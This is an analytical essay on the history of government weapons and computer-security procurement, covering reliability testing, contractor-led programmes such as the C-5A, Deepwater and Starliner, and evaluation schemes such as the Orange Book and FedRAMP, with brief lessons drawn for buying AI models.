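Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of purchasing, told the National Research Council's panel that the reliability problem became very serious in the mid-1990s. He blamed the reforms, which he said had eliminated military standards, ended central oversight of developmental testing and brought severe staff cuts. The Defense Science Board, which was less sure, thought that cancelling military specifications without adequate replacements had harmed development, but that reliability growth testing may have lapsed because experienced people left and managers wanted to save money in the short term. It also credited the reforms with "numerous beneficial initiatives" and thought many of the period's bad decisions would probably have happened without most of the reforms.

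The staff cuts are the main rival explanation. The purchasing workforce shrank by 23 percent between 1988 and 1994, according to GAO, and Congress ordered further cuts in each defence authorization act for fiscal years 1996 to 1999. Weapons were also becoming more complex and contained far more software. The requirements may have been part of the problem too, since the Department of Defense listed "unrealistically high" ones among the reasons for failure. If the Pentagon asks for 400 hours instead of 200, a radio that lasts 300 hours fails the requirement even though it is just as reliable.

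The timing also suggests that the reform was not the main cause of the early drop. Major weapons take many years to develop, so most systems that reached operational tests between 1996 and 2000 must have started under the old rules. The memo could still have affected them, because Perry encouraged contractors to propose alternatives to milspecs under existing contracts, and programmes could stop growth testing halfway through. But a change in mid-1994 seems unlikely to explain most of a decline that may have been visible by 1996.

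Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes kept growth testing, yet many of them still had high failure rates in operational tests. The Board attributes this to officials paying too little attention to the initial requirements and to programmes usually not correcting the faults they found. The Navy kept its own testers, but the share of its systems that passed as suitable also declined between 1999 and 2007. These comparisons give some evidence that neither growth testing nor government testers were enough without someone who had the money, time and authority to insist on repairs.

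McNally notes that many commercial electronic parts performed as well as their military counterparts in the Gulf War, or better, at a much lower price. The Defense Science Board found more problems with how the Pentagon used such parts than with the parts themselves. Programmes often chose them to save money without checking that they could withstand the heat and vibration of a military vehicle. The Board warned that building a commercial subsystem into a weapon frequently takes as much design and testing as developing a new one.

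The reform most likely made matters worse by removing a default. Under the old system, an official who knew little about reliability could cite the military standard, and the contract would then include growth testing. A performance specification requires someone to choose a measurable target, write it into the contract and check the result, and the Pentagon was losing the people who could do that. With enough engineers, the reform might have done little damage. The available figures can't show how much each cause contributed to the decline.

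### The partial restoration

The Pentagon began to reverse course in 2008. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008), a presentation by a senior testing official, describes the main steps. A policy memo in July required programmes to include reliability growth in design and development. Officials also drafted model contract language, began recruiting testers and reliability engineers, and set a goal of having contractors and government evaluators work from the same data.

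In 2009 the Pentagon adopted a new industry standard for reliability programmes. The National Research Council points out that the standard remained optional and left the programme and the contractor to negotiate the methods. The department has also stopped requiring officials to get a waiver to cite a detailed military specification, according to the Defense Standardization Program's *Document Waivers*.

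Results were slow to appear. DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) reported that the overall situation was not improving. It added that companies would not offer reliable products unless the government required every bidder to make the necessary investment, because cheaper, less reliable bids would otherwise win. This resembles the market for "lemons", except that the buyer could stop the process by asking every bidder for the same investment.

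Two years later the office's director, Michael Gilmore, still didn't see more systems meeting their requirements, but he saw "some demonstrable positive impacts" from better planning, Inside Defense reported. In his report for fiscal year 2014, Gilmore credited the office's work on reliability growth with a positive effect. C4ISRNET's *Audit finds gaps in cybersecurity of critical DoD systems* (2015) quoted the same report's finding that a "poor track record" on reliability persisted. In his final report, after more than seven years in the job, Gilmore still warned about equipment that soldiers could not count on in combat.

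GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) compared seven weapon programmes with commercial companies known for reliable products. The companies brought in reliability experts early and looked for faults in individual components before they built the whole system. The Pentagon had spent 25 years trying to buy more like a commercial company, but its programmes did not follow such practices consistently and often put speed first.

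The limited improvement is weak evidence on whether the 1994 reform caused the decline. The new standard was optional, and the National Research Council expected the effects to take years to appear because the systems take so long to develop.

Since 2025, officials have needed senior-level approval to buy a non-commercial product, a requirement that resembles Perry's waiver. In May of that year, the Pentagon gave contracting officers less than three weeks to review their open solicitations for such products above $250,000 (Breaking Defense, 2025). Officials in the 1990s treated the waiver rule as a ban, so the new requirement may deter more requests than officials refuse. The results are also less likely to become known this time. DOT&E kept publishing its verdicts in the 1990s while developmental testing shrank, but in 2025 the Pentagon cut DOT&E as well.

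### How far reliability stands in for safety

Reliability and safety overlap where a failure can kill someone, so a reliability test of a helicopter's rotor is to a large extent a safety test. The Department of Defense classifies parts whose failure could kill people as critical safety items.

The Pentagon's definition of suitability lists safety and reliability separately, and a weapon can have one without the other. A missile that doesn't launch when a sensor fails, for example, is unreliable but fairly safe. The decline in reliability after 1994 therefore doesn't show that weapons became less safe, and none of the figures above count accidents or injuries.

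Reliability is a useful parallel for the safety of an AI model. Both take long, tedious testing to measure, and neither shows in a demonstration, so a buyer that stops specifying and testing for safety runs a risk similar to the one the Pentagon took with reliability.

Reliability measurements carry over less well to AI. Mean time between failures describes how often something goes wrong in normal use, but an attacker trying to extract secret files from a model will look for the rare input that works and then use it repeatedly. Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. The National Research Council found that the Pentagon didn't require developmental and operational testers to use the same definition even for hardware. It is much easier to tell that a radio has stopped working than that a model has given a commander bad advice.

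## What happened when contractors were put in charge of whole programmes?

The 1994 reform stopped the Pentagon's programme managers from dictating how contractors built and tested weapons, but it left officials in charge of each programme. In other programmes, governments have given a company work that officials normally do, such as writing detailed requirements or certifying that the product meets them. Several of the best-known attempts went badly, and in two, engineers had warned about a fault years before the government acted. But NASA gave two companies wide freedom to design spacecraft, and one of the companies did well.

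| Programme | What the contractor took over | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|
| C-5A cargo aircraft, US Air Force, 1965 | Design, production and structural tests | Performance targets and acceptance |
| SBIRS missile-warning satellites, US Air Force, 1996 | Design and management of requirements | Funding and a right to watch |
| Future Combat Systems, US Army, 2002 | Choosing suppliers and making their products work together | Approval of requirements |
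| Deepwater ships and aircraft, US Coast Guard, 2002 | Detailed specifications, choice of suppliers, some certification | Broad performance goals and acceptance |
| Nimrod safety case, UK Ministry of Defence, early 2000s | The written argument that the aircraft was safe | Approval, with an outside adviser |
| Commercial crew spacecraft, NASA, 2014 | Design, ownership and operation | Safety requirements and certification |
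| IVAS headset, US Army, 2018 | Adapting a commercial product for soldiers | Setting the standard for acceptance |

### The C-5A and total package procurement

In the early 1960s the Pentagon had two complaints about its contracts, according to GAO's *C-5A Wing Modification* (1982). Companies bid below cost for development work, knowing the winner could recover its losses in production, when it no longer faced competition. Contractors also refused to fix faulty designs without more money. Air Force engineers had approved the drawings, so the board that hears contract disputes repeatedly ruled that the government had to pay.

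In total package procurement, the Pentagon used a single fixed-price contract to cover development, production and as much support as practical, with guarantees of cost, schedule and performance. It first used this approach for a major weapon system when it bought the C-5A, a very large cargo jet, from Lockheed. Under a policy of "disengagement", Air Force officials avoided approving Lockheed's detailed designs so that the company would remain fully responsible for them.

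The selection board had unanimously recommended Boeing, but the Pentagon chose Lockheed, whose bid was about $300 million lower. In a last-minute redesign, Lockheed had added 600 square feet of wing, making an already heavy aircraft heavier. It had also guaranteed a maximum empty weight. To get closer to that limit, it made the wing from thinner metal than the contract specified, which cut the weight by about 10,000 pounds.

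The theory of incomplete contracts predicts something like this. The Air Force could weigh an aircraft on delivery, and Lockheed owed $12,000 a day for each late one. But nobody could tell at that point whether the wing would last the intended 30,000 flying hours, so durability was easier to sacrifice. Lockheed may have acted in good faith, since it expected better fasteners and manufacturing to make up for the thinner metal. However, the contract did specify the thickness, so the Air Force's problem was enforcing the contract.

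In April 1967 an advisory group of more than 20 experts warned that the structure had little margin for error. It suggested looking into whether fatigue tests, in which machines bend a wing repeatedly to simulate years of flying, could be done earlier. Lockheed replied that its production schedule made this impossible. Air Force staff at Lockheed's plant saw questionable conduct but had instructions to stay out of the testing.

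Fatigue tests began in January 1970. To prove a service life of 30,000 hours, the test wing had to survive four times as many simulated hours. By September 1971 it had cracked beyond effective repair after 15,000 simulated hours, equivalent to 3,750 hours of service. The Air Force had already accepted 40 aircraft and committed to buying 81.

Lockheed's total responsibility had ended four months earlier, in May 1971, when the company was running out of money and the Pentagon agreed to reimburse its costs and fix its loss at $200 million. The Pentagon also released Lockheed from liability for defects in aircraft already delivered. New wings for 77 aircraft were expected to cost $1.5 billion. GAO's *C-5A Wing Modification Program* (1983) concluded that Lockheed still had a legal duty to do much of the repair without a fee, but that the Air Force had overlooked this and agreed to pay about $150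 million in fees. A guarantee gives a buyer little protection when the buyer needs the product and enforcing the guarantee might bankrupt its only maker.

GAO thought the Air Force had discovered the fault later because it depended on Lockheed for test results, but it found no problem with the quality of the tests. It said the Air Force did not need to build its own test facility, provided that officials monitored the contractor and a full lifetime of fatigue testing was completed before the production decision. This suggests that the timing of the tests mattered more than who ran them.

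### SBIRS and total system performance responsibility

The C-5A contract had a clause on "total system performance responsibility". In the 1990s the Pentagon gave the same name to a policy that made industry responsible for making a whole system work. Officials were to replace "oversight" with "insight", which meant roughly that they could follow the work but had less power to direct it.

The Air Force applied this approach to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), satellites that detect missile launches by their heat, and put the contractor in charge of managing requirements. A panel led by A. Thomas Young, a former aerospace executive, examined the results in the Defense Science Board/Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) and said the main SBIRS programme could be "a case study for how not to execute a space program". The estimated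 cost had roughly tripled since the contract was awarded, and the contractor's plan for testing software had been far too optimistic.

The panel found that the policy had also weakened the government's ability to supervise later programmes. Capable officials left when they saw they had little authority. Between 1992 and 2003, the number of authorised engineering and management officers at the Air Force's space purchasing centre fell from 1,428 to 856. The centre had come to rely heavily on lieutenants, mostly in programme management. An agency that hands over control because it lacks experienced staff may therefore find it harder to take control back.

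But SBIRS might well have gone over budget under closer supervision too. The contractor had bid $1.6 billion when the government's own most probable estimate was $2.4 billion, and most space programmes the panel studied had a predictable cost growth of 50 to 100 percent from the day of the contract. Users also kept adding requirements. The programme had 18 key performance requirements, when experience suggested that more than four or five would leave managers too little room for trade-offs.

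The panel found no systemic problem with industry's work, although it criticised the contractors on SBIRS and one other programme. Young had retired from Lockheed Martin, the SBIRS contractor, in 1995. Jablonski reported in an Air Force news story, *Report shows space programs improving*, that a follow-up review found space programmes were improving.

### Future Combat Systems and the lead systems integrator

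A lead systems integrator is a company that a government hires to design a collection of systems, choose suppliers for the parts and make everything work together. The Army hired Boeing, with the technology company SAIC, to do this for Future Combat Systems, a planned network of armoured vehicles, drones, sensors and software. The programme began development under an other transaction agreement and moved to an ordinary federal contract after criticism in Congress.

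The Army thought the job was too complex for its own staff. It worked with Boeing, the integrator, almost as a partner. This gave officials a close view of the work but, as congressional auditors warned, made it harder for them to judge it independently. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the programme in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. He objected that the vehicles did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the contract's fees gave the government little leverage over costs. Many of the technologies were also immature at the start, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the integrator.

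### Deepwater's patrol boats

The Coast Guard's older fleet included 93 cutters and patrol boats and 207 aircraft, many of which were due to retire within a few years of one another. *Coast Guard Deepwater Acquisition Programs* (O'Rourke, 2010) says the Coast Guard thought its purchasing staff was too small to manage such a large replacement programme. In June 2002 it hired a joint venture led by Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as lead systems integrator. Critics later said the contract let the companies define and modify specifications, tailor requirements to their own products, and certify for themselves that they had met some of the goals.

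One early project was to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. Bollinger Shipyards did the work as a subcontractor. The main evidence on the hulls comes from the record of a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing, *Compliance with Requirements of the Coast Guard's Deepwater Contract* (2007). Engineer Scott Sampson testified that his former Navy office had designed a similar extension for another boat and thought Bollinger's method had a high risk of failure. In 2002 the office warned the Coast Guard's boat engineers, the Deepwater programme office and the shipyard.

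The head of the boat engineers asked what it would cost for Navy specialists to spend 14 days at the shipyard and analyse how the longer boat would behave at sea, and was told $42,000. According to Sampson, the programme office would not provide the money.

The shipyard delivered the first converted boat, the *Matagorda*, in March 2004. That September its deck and side buckled in waves reportedly four to six feet high. Repairs and limits on where the boats could sail did not solve the problem, and in November 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight converted boats, which had cost about $96 million. The Navy review might not have saved them, since the programme office had already ignored one warning, but it would have cost less than 0.05% of that amount.

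The Justice Department later accused Bollinger of misrepresenting the strength of the hulls. The government said the shipyard's calculations gave twice the true figure, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2015). A judge dismissed the case in 2013, but an appeal court revived it, and Bollinger settled for $8.5 million in 2015, Professional Mariner (2016) reported. The settlement did not establish whether the shipyard had lied, but the Coast Guard had relied on Bollinger's own safety calculation and turned down a chance to have someone else check the design.

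The boats' electronics are better evidence of what can happen when a contractor certifies its own work. Michael DeKort, a project manager at Lockheed Martin, complained within the company, then to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, and finally in an online video. The inspector general upheld two of his four complaints in *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007).

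The first was about fire safety. The contract required "low smoke" cable, because the older kind gives off dense, toxic smoke when it burns. About 85 cables on each boat did not comply, but the contractor certified that they did. The contractor asked for an exemption in May 2004. The Coast Guard granted it in December, after accepting several of the boats and without finding out how flammable or toxic the cables were.

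The second problem concerned electronics mounted outside. The contractor certified that they met the contract's weather standard, although 30 components on the patrol boats and 12 on the small boats they carried had failed to meet it or had never been tested against it. The certificate for the *Matagorda* stated that no weather requirements applied, but cited the military standard that contained them. The Coast Guard did not learn of the problem until July 2005, by which time it had accepted seven boats. The inspector general thought the Coast Guard would have noticed earlier if it had read the certificate.

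By then the Coast Guard could either withdraw the boats for repairs, when it was already short of patrol boats, or waive the requirement and accept the risk. The contractor asked for a waiver, arguing that tests would be "time consuming, expensive, and of limited value".

DeKort's other two complaints failed because the contract required so little. The security cameras had blind spots, for example, but the contract required only a video surveillance system and did not specify its coverage. The Coast Guard had left this requirement vague, and it had also failed to enforce others that were clear.

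DeKort told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that, in another case, Lockheed had bought non-waterproof radios for the small boats. Managers refused to replace them because the Coast Guard had already accepted the design. When the Coast Guard asked to test the first set of equipment, it happened to rain and several radios short-circuited. Lockheed then went back to the original model.

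Observers disagreed about the cause of Deepwater's problems. According to O'Rourke, some blamed the use of a private integrator, which left companies to supervise themselves. Congress's auditors and the Defense Acquisition University thought the approach was basically valid but the contract was flawed. The contract paid bonuses for "attitude and effort", had too few penalties, and gave the Coast Guard too little authority in technical disputes. In May 2006, well after the *Matagorda* buckled, the Coast Guard extended the contract by 43 months for good performance. DeKort doubted that a better contract or more oversight would have helped. He thought dozens of people could have prevented the failures under the existing contract by acting on what they knew.

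Other parts of Deepwater went better. In 2007 GAO found that seven of ten classes of ship and aircraft were on or ahead of schedule. Another Lockheed engineer, Robert Braden, testified that his team had successfully installed new communications equipment on older cutters. But being on schedule is weak evidence of safety, and Braden was describing his own team's work.

### Taking control back

In April 2007 the Coast Guard's commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, announced that the service would become its own systems integrator. He said the Coast Guard had "relied too much on contractors to do the work of government". It began to write more detailed specifications and hire more staff.

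The Coast Guard also asked Navy engineers to check its largest new cutter, whose hull might not have lasted the intended 30 years. The engineers concluded that the Coast Guard's redesign would be strong enough for the third to eighth ships, but wanted more data on the first two. The programme office had declined to buy this kind of independent review for the patrol boats.

The Coast Guard still took a risk in 2008 when it ordered a new class of patrol boat before approving a full requirements document or a test plan. It reduced that risk by using a proven design and placing its own staff at the shipyard. It also prepared its own cost estimates, which put the likely cost of some of the ships and aircraft up to $2.7 billion, or about 39 percent, above the joint venture's prediction. That prediction had probably missed some of the extra cost from the start.

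Congress restricted lead systems integrators in stages. A 2006 law generally barred companies in that role at the Pentagon from having a direct financial interest in the systems they helped to buy. A 2008 law banned new Pentagon integrator contracts for major systems from October 2010. Congress imposed a similar ban on the Coast Guard in 2010, with exceptions for some work already under way.

### Nimrod's safety case

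In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. He concluded in a 2009 report that leaking fuel had probably touched a hot air duct. The danger came from decades-old design decisions, so outsourcing the safety work did not create it.

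But the Ministry of Defence had recently had a good chance to find the hazard. It had hired BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, to write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, yet presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that the ministry had hired as independent adviser, failed to check the work properly. The ministry's own team left the project to a fairly junior official with too little supervision.

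Haddon-Cave thought all three organisations had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had shifted attention from safety to budgets. The ministry had the formal safeguards a careful buyer would want, including a safety analysis by the designer and an independent reviewer, but neither was much use because nobody was seriously trying to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous.

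### A headset without a pass mark

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), is closer to an AI purchase because it began as a commercial product. The Pentagon's inspector general criticised the Army for setting no minimum level of user acceptance, and warned that the Army could waste up to the full value of the agreement on a device soldiers might not want to use.

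A member of Congress disclosed that most of the soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. But without a minimum level, the Army had no agreed point at which such results would stop the purchase. By October 2025 it had spent $1.5 billion without choosing an effective prototype, according to Toh and Gledhill. It had announced that Anduril would take over the contract from Microsoft, but had not disclosed how it was changing its tests. The Army avoided the worst mistake of the C-5A programme, which was to buy in large numbers before finding the problems.

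### Two spacecraft, similar contracts

After the space shuttle retired in 2011, NASA depended on Russia to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with two American companies, Boeing (up to $4.2 billion) and SpaceX (up to $2.6 billion). The companies would design, own and operate their spacecraft. NASA set the safety requirements, paid when the companies reached agreed milestones, and had to certify each spacecraft before it could begin regular flights.

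SpaceX flew its first astronauts in May 2020, years later than planned, and began regular missions that November. One of its capsules had exploded during a ground test in 2019, with nobody inside, and SpaceX changed the design before it flew a crew.

Boeing's Starliner first flew in December 2019, also without a crew. Its clock was off by 11 hours, so it fired its thrusters at the wrong time and used too much fuel to reach the station. During the flight, engineers found a second software error that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after separating. Boeing had tested the software in segments and not simulated the mission from start to finish.

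A joint review by NASA and Boeing produced 80 recommendations. In 2020 NASA officials admitted that they had not overseen the software closely enough. They said they had watched SpaceX more closely because its methods were unfamiliar, and had trusted Boeing more because it had worked with NASA for decades. If that is right, SpaceX produced the better result under closer oversight.

In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts to the station, but several thrusters failed on the way and helium leaked from the propulsion system. NASA sent the spacecraft home empty, and the astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its investigators blamed faulty hardware, gaps in the tests meant to prove the hardware fit for flight, and poor leadership. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, pointed out that Boeing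 had built the spacecraft but NASA had accepted it.

### What separates the failures from the success

The amount of design work a government hands over doesn't explain these results. NASA gave its suppliers a great deal of freedom, and two companies with similar contracts produced very different spacecraft.

It seems to matter more whether someone in government can act on bad news. Experts identified the weakness in the C-5A's wing three years before the fatigue tests began, and the weakness in the patrol boats' hulls two years before the *Matagorda* buckled. The buyers had enough evidence to investigate, but both programmes carried on as planned. NASA also made mistakes with Starliner, but it could refuse to certify the spacecraft and decide not to bring astronauts home in it.

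NASA could make that decision because it had another way to bring the crew home. The Air Force had no other aircraft that could carry the Army's largest equipment, and the Coast Guard had no spare patrol boats, so both had strong reasons to accept a defective product. Paying for two suppliers makes a threat to reject one of them believable, though it may look wasteful while both are doing well.

NASA also started with decades of experience in human spaceflight, whereas the Coast Guard hired an integrator partly because it lacked the staff to do the job itself. Governments may hand over control when they are already poorly equipped to run a programme. If so, some of these programmes might have failed under government management too.

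The sample is also biased, because investigators write long reports about disasters and rarely about contracts that go well. Cost overruns and delays are particularly weak evidence that contractor control has failed. In 2008 GAO found that the Pentagon's 95 major weapon programmes would cost 26 percent more than first estimated and were on average 21 months late. It listed heavy reliance on contractors as only one of four factors that could affect results, alongside changing requirements, turnover among programme managers and software problems. A fairer test would compare all the programmes in which governments handed this kind of work to contractors with similar programmes that they ran themselves.

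## Did governments succeed in making vendors build secure computers?

Governments succeeded in spreading basic protections but mostly failed to get the strong security they had asked for. Their attempt is a closer precedent for AI than ships or spacecraft, because companies sold the same computers to banks, universities and the military, and because buyers can't tell from a demonstration whether a computer is secure.

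In the 1960s people in different rooms began to share one computer, and the US military wanted users with different security clearances to share one too. In 1972 a panel advising the Air Force estimated that not having such a machine cost $100 million a year. The panel assumed that the government would write a specification and suppliers would build to it, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, pushed through a different plan. Companies would design and sell their own products, and the government would publish criteria and grade the products against them.

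### From D to A1

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book, came out in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued it two years later. It had seven classes, and all but the lowest required both security features and assurance, meaning evidence that the features worked.

| Class | Main features | Main evidence from the vendor | Evaluators' own attempts to get around the security |
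|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | None; the product had failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | Manuals, test records, a description of the design | At least 5 |
| C2 | Individual accountability, with a log of who did what | As for C1 | At least 5 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | A model of the security rules, which could be informal | At least 15 |
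| B2 | Mandatory control over everything in the system | A formal model, and a search for covert channels | At least 15 |
| B3 | Security software small enough to analyse | A convincing argument that the design matched the model | At least 15 |
| A1 | As for B3 | A mathematical specification of the design, checked against the model partly by proof | At least 25 |

The biggest change came between C2 and B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decided who could read it. From B1 upwards, the system also enforced security labels. It stopped a user with a secret clearance from opening a top secret file, whoever owned it, and kept programs from copying secret material into a file that users with lower clearances could read.

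A covert channel leaks information through something not designed to carry it. For example, a program with access to secret files might keep the processor busy in a pattern that another program can time. Removing every covert channel would have slowed computers too much, so the Pentagon gave rough limits on the leak rate. It regarded more than 100 bits per second as high and less than 1 as acceptable for most purposes.

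Even A1 did not require proof that the finished program matched its design. Officials had hoped to add that requirement later, but *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that in one project a trained specialist could verify only about two to six lines of code a day. Boyer and Moore, two experts on automated proof, called the compromise "nonsense". Peter Neumann, of the research institute SRI, defended it, arguing that the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished evaluating the system.

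### Who did the grading

The evaluators came from the government and from research centres it funded. They worked for the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. A vendor that wanted a rating had to hand over its source code and complete design documents and let the evaluators question its staff. The evaluators published the rating and their findings, but told the vendor privately about vulnerabilities so it could fix them.

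The evaluators were willing to disappoint a large company. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2. In 1984 it received only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the computer too much, but a competing product included it and earned C2.

Vague criteria caused other disputes. C2 required controls over "named objects", for instance, and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether that included the channels through which running programs communicate. The evaluators had the final say. By the mid-1980s they were also demanding detailed design documents for C2 products, and vendors hired people to write these for the evaluators rather than for their own engineers.

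### C2 by 1992

The Pentagon's computer security officials had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up quickly. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above.

The government had meanwhile begun to push for the lower class, C2. In July 1987 it issued a national policy that required C2 protections within five years on systems whose users were not all allowed to see the same sensitive information. Baker's *Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, a guide for the Pentagon's analysts, says that when no suitable rated product existed, the analysts could assess the system themselves as an interim measure.

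Lipner thinks the "C2 by '92" policy worked. Vendors completed two to four evaluations a year until 1991, and a peak of 17 in 1994. The peak came two years after the deadline, so many agencies probably relied on unrated systems for a while. But most vendors submitted their standard operating system. It became hard for an agency to buy a commercial system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation, so officials no longer had to insist on the requirement in each purchase.

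Other customers got the same features. C2 protections, including access controls and audit logs, are now common in commercial systems. This is the best evidence that a government can raise the security of a mass-market product, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

A rating could also cover less than a buyer might assume. In 1996, the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with their floppy drives disabled and no network connection.

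### The secure systems that hardly anyone bought

In 1981, the computer company DEC planned an A1 product, a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel was a layer of software between the hardware and the operating system that would enforce the labels. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that it divided one computer into several isolated virtual ones. Customers could keep using DEC's standard operating systems and applications on each.

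A prototype was running by 1984, but full field tests with outside users did not begin until late 1989. By then newer VAX computers were faster and cheaper, and much of the market had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. The kernel also lacked support for Ethernet, a common way of connecting computers in an office. US export rules would have made it hard to sell the system even to close allies. DEC cancelled the project in 1990 because Lipner, the responsible manager, did not expect it to make money, though some of the people involved thought there were enough customers.

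Honeywell brought an A1 system to market, a communications processor called SCOMP, but sold fewer than 30 and never broke even on it. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that aiming for A1 instead of B3 would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent, so the company dropped the formal proofs. IBM built a B2 operating system, then gave it to a consultancy that Walker had founded.

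MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Secure systems took years to develop and evaluate, which made them expensive and out of date, so agencies bought newer, less secure ones. The small market then raised the price further. If the extra security work costs $10 million, it adds about $333,000 to each of 30 sales, but only $333 to each of 30,000.

Agencies also failed to buy what they had asked for. One person MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed recalled that solicitations implied strong security, but officials later waived or weakened the requirements.

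The officials may have had good reasons. In an experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory, a military email system based on the standard model of mandatory security proved almost unusable. Banks had little use for the labels either, since they worried more about people altering records than reading them. The Pentagon had specified a kind of security that few customers valued, and that its own staff may not have valued either. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's costs appear to outweigh its benefits, and that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built products.

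### The Ada requirement

The Pentagon also tried to control how programmers wrote its software. In the 1970s its systems used an estimated 450 programming languages. The Pentagon sponsored a new one, Ada, partly to encourage better engineering, and made Ada compulsory for new software in 1987, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997).

The Pentagon's requirement to use the programming language Ada did not apply to commercial products. In a memo of August 1994, which Bassman (1994) posted to an online forum, the Pentagon told officials to use commercial software whenever it met their needs. Only software that the Pentagon had to develop for itself needed to be in Ada, and even then a contractor could seek a waiver by showing that another language would cost less over the system's life. The Pentagon also assured officials that the requirement still applied after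 Defense Secretary Perry's order against military standards two months earlier.

The Ada rule exempted commercial products, so it covered a smaller share of the Pentagon's software each time an agency chose one, even though no one had decided to relax the rule. Enforcement was also weak. Many programmes ignored the waiver process, and Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that no Pentagon official had cracked down on them.

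The Pentagon hoped that Ada would spread to commercial software, as C2 features did, but in one study it accounted for only 2 percent of US applications. The commercial software market grew so fast that the Pentagon's share of it shrank. Ada's tools came late and cost more than those for rival languages, few leading universities taught it, and programmers had better career prospects if they learned another language.

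The National Research Council's committee thought Ada had given the Pentagon better weapons software at a lower lifetime cost, though it admitted the data were poor. It found the rule requiring Ada often counterproductive in finance, logistics and other fields where commercial products dominated. It recommended either keeping the rule for software used in combat and spending about $15 million a year on support for the language, or dropping the rule entirely.

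Assistant Secretary Emmett Paige dropped the Ada requirement in April 1997. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (1997), told officials to choose programming languages on engineering grounds. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, confirmed that they no longer needed waivers. The requirement therefore ended even for weapons, where the Pentagon was the main customer and the committee had found benefits.

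### The Common Criteria

The NSA evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries created their own schemes, and companies that sold in Europe had to be evaluated twice. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The Orange Book had tied security features to assurance, the evidence that those features work, to keep the choice easy for buyers. The Common Criteria largely separated the two, so a product with few features could aim for very strong assurance. One of the people behind the Orange Book told MacKenzie and Pottinger that buyers would now pick and choose and "get hurt real bad".

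In the late 1990s, outside researchers began publicly demonstrating security holes in commercial products. Evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones, which is perhaps the most damaging finding about the effort. Evaluators had spent years checking features and documents, but attackers often used flaws that were elsewhere or too small for that kind of review to catch.

In 2014 the American arm of the Common Criteria announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that it would test only specific features. Such tests are quicker and easier to repeat, but by switching to them the government gave up on grading the security of the whole product.

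### FedRAMP and a product already in use

Agencies now rent much of their computing from companies' data centres (the cloud). In 2011 the US government told agencies to use the cloud whenever they could find a secure, reliable and cost-effective option. It also created FedRAMP, a programme to review each cloud product once for all agencies. The company selling the product hires and pays an outside assessor. An agency can then do its own review and start using the product before FedRAMP has finished.

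In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of how FedRAMP handled GCC High, Microsoft's cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP then asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Members of the review team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail, but Microsoft sent only partial answers. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

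The Justice Department took Microsoft's side. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the many services in the package. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to buyers. According to a summary of the team's findings, a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" GCC High.

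Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. ProPublica relied partly on unnamed officials, but its findings are strong evidence that FedRAMP felt unable to refuse GCC High, because the reason appears in the programme's own document. The findings do not establish that GCC High was insecure. The Orange Book's evaluators had an easier decision with IBM, since a lower grade did not oblige anyone to stop using the product.

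FedRAMP may be even less able to refuse services now. It has about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, $10 million, while the administration encourages agencies to adopt AI tools that run in the cloud. In 2024 the White House wanted it to validate companies' security claims, but its parent agency now says FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

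### Which problems carry over to AI models

Slow evaluation is likely to be a bigger problem for AI. Evaluating Blacker, an A1 system for protecting military networks, took five years, and AI companies often replace a model within a year. Automated tests help because an agency can rerun them on each new version, but people can't review design documents that quickly.

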